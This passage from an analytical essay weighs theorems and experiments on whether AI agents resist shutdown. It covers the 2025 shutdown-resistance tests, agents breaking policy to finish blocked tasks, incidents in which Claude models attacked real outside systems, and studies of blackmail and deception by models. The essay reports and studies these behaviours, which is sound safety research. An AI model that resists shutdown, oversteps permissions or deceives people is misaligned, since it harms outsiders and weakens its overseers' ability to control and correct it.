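The conditions are about behavior, so researchers can test them without looking inside the agent. Building an agent that meets them is harder. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that finds a shutdown instructable policy if one exists, but it requires the person's true utility function to check vigilance and caution. As they acknowledge, a designer who knew that function could build an agent to maximize it. They suggest several substitutes, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer actions that people can reverse. But the theorem requires vigilance to hold with certainty, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

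### The symmetry argument

People often treat theorems about misbehavior as reasons to worry about AI. Someone who finds the theorems about deference equally convincing could argue as follows:

1. A model in which an idealized agent resists shutdown is a reason to be more concerned about real systems.
2. Models in which an idealized agent accepts shutdown are no further from real systems than models in which one resists.
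3. If two models are equally close to real systems, a reason for concern in one should count as much as a reason for reassurance in the other.
4. So models of deference should lower people's concern by about as much as models of resistance raise it.

Freedman and Gleave suggest a similar even-handedness when they warn that changes in assumptions could invalidate an "(in)corrigibility result".

The second premise seems roughly right. The off-switch game and many models of power-seeking assume a robot that calculates expected utilities perfectly. A critic who dismisses the game because real systems don't calculate expected utilities should dismiss the three-state warehouse robot for the same reason.

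The third premise needs a qualification, because either kind of result matters mainly to people who doubted its conclusion. The off-switch game should reassure someone who thought every capable agent would resist shutdown, but not someone who already assumed a well-designed agent could accept it.

### One counterexample

"Agents of this kind are safe" and "no agent of this kind can be safe" are both universal claims, so one unsafe agent refutes the first and one safe agent refutes the second. A common reply to the symmetry argument cites only the first refutation. If there were no other considerations, neither side would have a logical advantage.

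Showing that an agent is safe is harder than showing that it is unsafe, because a safe agent has to behave well in every situation it will face. The off-switch theorem covers every possible belief about U, but only for a single decision and a person who makes no mistakes. The result failed when Freedman and Gleave added more rounds. By contrast, the three-state robot remains unsafe in its original situation even if it would comply in another.

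The pessimist's claim is also hard to prove, because it has to cover every possible design, including those like Thornley's that drop one of the conditions an impossibility theorem assumes. If the dispute is about whether anyone could ever build a safe agent, optimists need only one design that works.

### Unequal costs

Another reply is that wrongly trusting a dangerous system is worse than wrongly distrusting a safe one. Neth says that even one failure to defer could be catastrophic, because some changes to the world are irreversible. This is a reason to demand more evidence before trusting a system, but it doesn't make a theorem about resistance stronger evidence than a theorem about deference.

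Suppose a company gains 1 by releasing a system that accepts shutdown and loses 99 by releasing one that resists. It should release the system only if the chance of resistance is below 1 percent. Its engineers start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If a misbehavior theorem doubles the odds, the chance rises to about 18 percent. If a safety theorem then halves the odds, the chance returns to 10 percent. The two theorems had equal and opposite effects on the odds, but the company still shouldn't release the system.

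A ventilator, by contrast, may do more harm by shutting down on a mistaken order than by ignoring a correct one.

### Who chooses the design

Defenders of the symmetry argument could go further and say that existence proofs of safe behavior should count for more, because engineers can choose to copy a safe design and avoid a dangerous one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) takes this approach by treating the conditions of its safety theorem as specifications for the designer to meet.

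The advantage is real if designers know how to build the agent and want to. Both conditions are doubtful for the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes a robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

Competition could make this worse as systems improve. When the shelf robot was 60 percent sure of its plan, waiting for a faultless manager raised its average payoff by 4. If it were 95 percent sure, acting at once would earn an average of 9 and waiting would earn 9.5, a gain of only 0.5. If the manager's time cost more than that, a company that cared only about the average payoff would have the robot act without asking. Other companies might still have it ask because their customers want machines they can stop.

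A company can also get a design it didn't choose, because training doesn't let anyone set a network's goals directly. Schlatter and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by *ShutdownMod* (2026), found that unfinished tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier language models, which their developers presumably didn't want. But the doubt about training also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's case for probable power-seeking, which depends on an untested assumption about which goals training produces.

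### Possibility and assurance

The symmetry argument succeeds when the claim is only that something is possible. If the three-state robot is enough to show that an agent could resist shutdown without wanting to survive, then the off-switch game is enough to show that an agent could have a reason to accept shutdown. It is inconsistent to accept one of these conclusions and reject the other because "it's only a model."

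The argument fails when somebody has to give an assurance about a particular system. To apply the off-switch theorem, engineers would have to show that the system tries to maximize what people want, that its formula for what they want has no serious errors, that its supervisors make few enough mistakes, that they know whatever it knows, that asking them costs nothing, and that it gains nothing by staying on for later decisions. If the engineers were 90 percent sure of each condition, and the six were independent, they could be 53 percent sure that all of them held. The system might still accept shutdown if one condition failed, so the chance that it would accept is at least 53 percent.

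A misbehavior theorem can set a minimum probability of resistance in the same way. But with the figures in the earlier example, a 5 percent minimum for resistance is enough to stop a release, while a 53 percent minimum for deference is far too low to approve one.

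## Moving from "it can happen" to how often and why it happens

A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know how likely it is to resist shutdown, and in what circumstances. An existence proof can rule out the answer "never", but someone has to observe real systems to choose among the remaining answers.

### Updating on an existence proof

Suppose an engineer is unsure whether robots with ordinary goals would resist shutdown. A theorist then proves that such a robot can resist. The engineer's probability for "impossible" drops to zero, and the other two grow in proportion until they add up to 1:

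| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.5 | 0 |
| Possible but rare | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Common | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The probability of "common" has doubled, so the engineer should be more worried. But "rare" is still four times as probable as "common", as it was before the proof, because the theorem is true whether resistance is rare or common.

The size of the change depends on how much the engineer doubted the possibility. Someone who started with 0.02 on "impossible" and 0.784 and 0.196 on the other two options would also end up at 0.8 and 0.2, but would have learned almost nothing. If "impossible" meant impossible with current training methods, a theorem about an idealized agent doesn't reduce the engineer's 0.5 to zero.

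A single observation of a real system can change the engineer's probabilities much more. Let "rare" mean one run in 1,000 and "common" mean three runs in ten. If the engineer picks one run at random and the robot resists, the probability of "common" rises from 0.2 to about 0.99, because that outcome is 300 times as likely if resistance is common. But suppose a team kept trying until a robot resisted, and reported only that run. A persistent team would have succeeded either way, so the probabilities return to 0.8 for "rare" and 0.2 for "common". Knowing the number of failed attempts would help the engineer tell the two apart. If the robot complied 499 times before it first resisted, the rate is almost certainly not three in ten.

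### What a prevalence claim needs

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured how often AI agents take forbidden shortcuts. Each of their tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that broke a written policy in most versions of the task. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The study has the four things a prevalence claim needs:

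1. A population of systems and situations. The researchers used ten language models and seven tasks, each in eight versions.
2. A sampling rule. Every model attempted every version three times, which made 1,680 runs.
3. A behavior that people can score consistently. A program checked the state of the computer for signs of the shortcut, and the researchers added two cases after reading the records.
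4. A rate with its uncertainty. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent, and the researchers gave a 95 percent interval for each model.

The 5.1 percent figure averages very different cases. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Other models or tasks could have given a very different average. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that treating the results as estimates of risk in real use could be misleading.

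This clustering also increases the uncertainty. The two Gemini models took the shortcut 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight. If all 1,680 runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for that gap would be about 11 to 19 points. The interval widened to between 5 and 27 points when the researchers accounted for many runs sharing the same task.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. Similarly, medical researchers often find no cases of a suspected side effect in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, gives a rule for samples larger than 30: if an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for its rate is 3/*n*.

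If a robot never resists shutdown in 300 independent trials, the upper limit on its rate of resistance is about 1 percent. A robot that resisted 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing no resistance in those trials, so the result doesn't rule that rate out. At that rate, a company that issues 10,000 stop orders a day could face about 100 refusals a day. For the two models that showed no resistance in their trials, the upper limit is 1.8 percent.

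The guide also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the event, because an agent that found a shortcut the scoring program didn't check for would also have a clean record. The limit applies only to situations like those in the sample.

### The shutdown tests of 2025

Once a real system has resisted shutdown, nobody needs a theorem to show that this can happen. A model of shutdown resistance then becomes one of several candidate explanations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a system might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, not because it is working against people. The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* also makes this point about confusion, and argues that concerning behavior alone does not establish that a system is misaligned.

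In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with their own shutdown. The models were solving a series of math problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad summarizes the results for thirteen models in a 2026 version of the study. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent.

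The obvious explanation for a reader of science fiction is that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues for a more ordinary one. The models had orders both to finish the math problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which order mattered more. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions:

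| Instructions | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The first row therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged 93 percent of its shutdowns, and the two groups' rates are not directly comparable.

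In another 1,000 runs, the researchers went back to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after Gemini had submitted its answers. It always complied. This helps to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | If shutdown clearly takes priority | If shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model values staying on for its own sake | Some resistance probably remains | Some resistance probably remains |
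| The model wants to finish its task | Resistance depends on how it weighs the instruction against the task | Resistance disappears |
| The model misunderstands which instruction matters more | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears |

Resistance disappeared in both cases, which counts against a strong survival drive. A weak one could remain, since 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a resistance rate of up to 0.3 percent. Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as a puzzle. In a third of the runs where it did not immediately comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

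The results also help to choose between two of the earlier models, because Gemini behaved more like the parcel robot than the three-state warehouse robot. The parcel robot earned a reward only for its delivery, so it had no reason to stay on afterwards. The warehouse robot earned a reward for every step it kept running, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown both before and after finishing its work.

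The parcel robot is also compatible with the effect of clearer instructions, since it complies if the penalty for disobeying a clear order is large enough. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly argued that the models may infer that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but give more weight to explicit instructions. Another replied that wanting to finish a particular task differs from a general, trained tendency toward self-preservation, and that the tests give little evidence of such a tendency.

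The reply seems right about these tests. But the parcel model requires only the narrower motive, and a system with only that motive can still cause problems for a company if its instructions are unclear. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Google DeepMind's researchers tested both in their own setting, so small differences in wording can matter.

Thorstad draws a narrower conclusion from Palisade's study, arguing that it covered a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last point is fair for runs in which the instructions told the models to comply, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted about nine times in ten. Still, it takes more evidence to infer catastrophe from models' resistance while working on math problems.

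### Testing whether usefulness matters

The parcel model can fit almost any result if its defenders can choose the penalty for disobedience after seeing the result. Researchers can test the model more easily by varying how useful the forbidden action is, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their eight versions of each task.

When the official procedure worked and the policy forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that an agent could finish only by breaking the policy, agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210. In two other versions, where the policy allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task than when it did. Both differences are what one would expect if agents take shortcuts in order to complete the task.

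Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but the official procedure still worked in that version, so they could succeed without the shortcut however much was at stake. The result is therefore little evidence against the parcel model, in which a more valuable parcel gives the robot more reason to jam its switch. A better test would raise the stakes and block the official procedure at the same time.

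Not every agent broke the rules when the procedure was blocked. In one run of the cloud budget task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A theorem about an optimal agent with one fixed reward function doesn't predict which of these a trained model will do.

### Four incidents outside the laboratory

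*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

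In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a neighboring system after its intended target had shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 confused the fictional company with a real one with almost the same name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried repeatedly to abandon the task, and attacked other systems when the command to stop didn't work.

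These cases settle the question of possibility, but their frequency depends on the population:

| Population | Rate |
|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, including many with no connection to hacking | 7 runs, or about 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, from Anthropic's July report | 6 runs, or about 1 in 23,500 |
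| 150 runs in which Mythos 5 faced a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution | Severely harmful actions in 82 percent |

The first row could be used to reassure the public and the last to alarm it, but neither is an estimate of how often Claude does harm in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no comparable opportunity. In the simulation, another AI system was trying to bring out bad behavior, and Claude was correct when it concluded that its surroundings were fake. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in practice. Comparisons between models in the same simulation are more informative. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs.

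Anthropic first explained the incidents in July by saying that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation for relying too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Its new explanation is that some of the models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, and that all of them were willing to risk harm to complete their task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight.

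The evidence for discounting in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1 percent that way. The researchers also replayed a key moment with added signs that the target was real. Mythos 5 then mentioned this possibility much more often, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

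Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. It took some action against the real system in 69 percent of replays. A notice that access was forbidden lowered this to 23 percent, and a direct order lowered it to zero.

The parcel model fits part of this evidence. None of the AI models needed a survival drive or a wish for power, and in at least two incidents the trouble began after the legitimate route to the goal had disappeared, much as in the blocked tasks of *Instrumental Choices*. In one replay, researchers gave the internal research model an approved way to abandon its task without penalty soon after its target shut down, and the model took that option every time.

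But the parcel robot knows exactly what its actions will do, whereas several Claude models misjudged their situation. The overconfident robot in the off-switch game is a closer match, because it acts without asking when it is too sure of its plan. Suppose an agent values finding the hidden information at 1 and harm to an outsider at −10. It attacks if it puts the chance that the target is real below 10 percent. It might attack because it cares too little about harm, or because it has misread strong evidence that the target is real. A developer would want to know which, because teaching the agent to care about outsiders won't correct a mistaken belief that there are none.

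When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if the reminder came three steps earlier. Neither robot example explains this difference. An agent that remembers its instructions and maximizes expected utility shouldn't become less obedient because it has taken a few more steps. Mythos 5's behavior looks more like a habit of continuing what it has started, which few of the theorems describe.

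### Lessons from the chimpanzees

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable results. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded and counted all of Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them.

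Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. They object that many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, and describe models as if they had human intentions. Researchers also build elaborate stories that steer a model toward bad behavior. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the story left it no other way to reach its goal. Such a test shows that a model can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so in a less contrived situation.

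A frightening scenario can also make ordinary confusion look sinister. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better, nobody worries when it wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some reports of shutdown resistance likewise describe a model wavering between two conflicting instructions. The experiments with clearer instructions suggest that this was largely true of the 2025 tests.

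Some researchers label their own results carefully. In one study of a simulated stock trader that lied about insider trading, the researchers called their single example "an existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behavior was in practice. But others can still cite the result as evidence that models commonly deceive their users.

Defenders of these demonstrations can reply that a case doesn't need to be typical to refute a safety claim. If a developer says its model will never blackmail anyone, one contrived case shows the claim is false, whether the model was scheming or confused.

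This is a good reply to "never", but the developer could still say that blackmail is rare in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues consider a related defense, that anecdotes are enough when the worst case would be terrible. They compare a single incident to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out. To tell whether the player is a cheat or made a mistake, we have to see whether it keeps happening.

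The 2026 incidents give the demonstrations some further support. A configuration error created a situation in which a model was told that it was in a simulation, connected to the real internet and given a task it couldn't complete. Anthropic had never tested that combination, and before the incidents a critic could have called it contrived.
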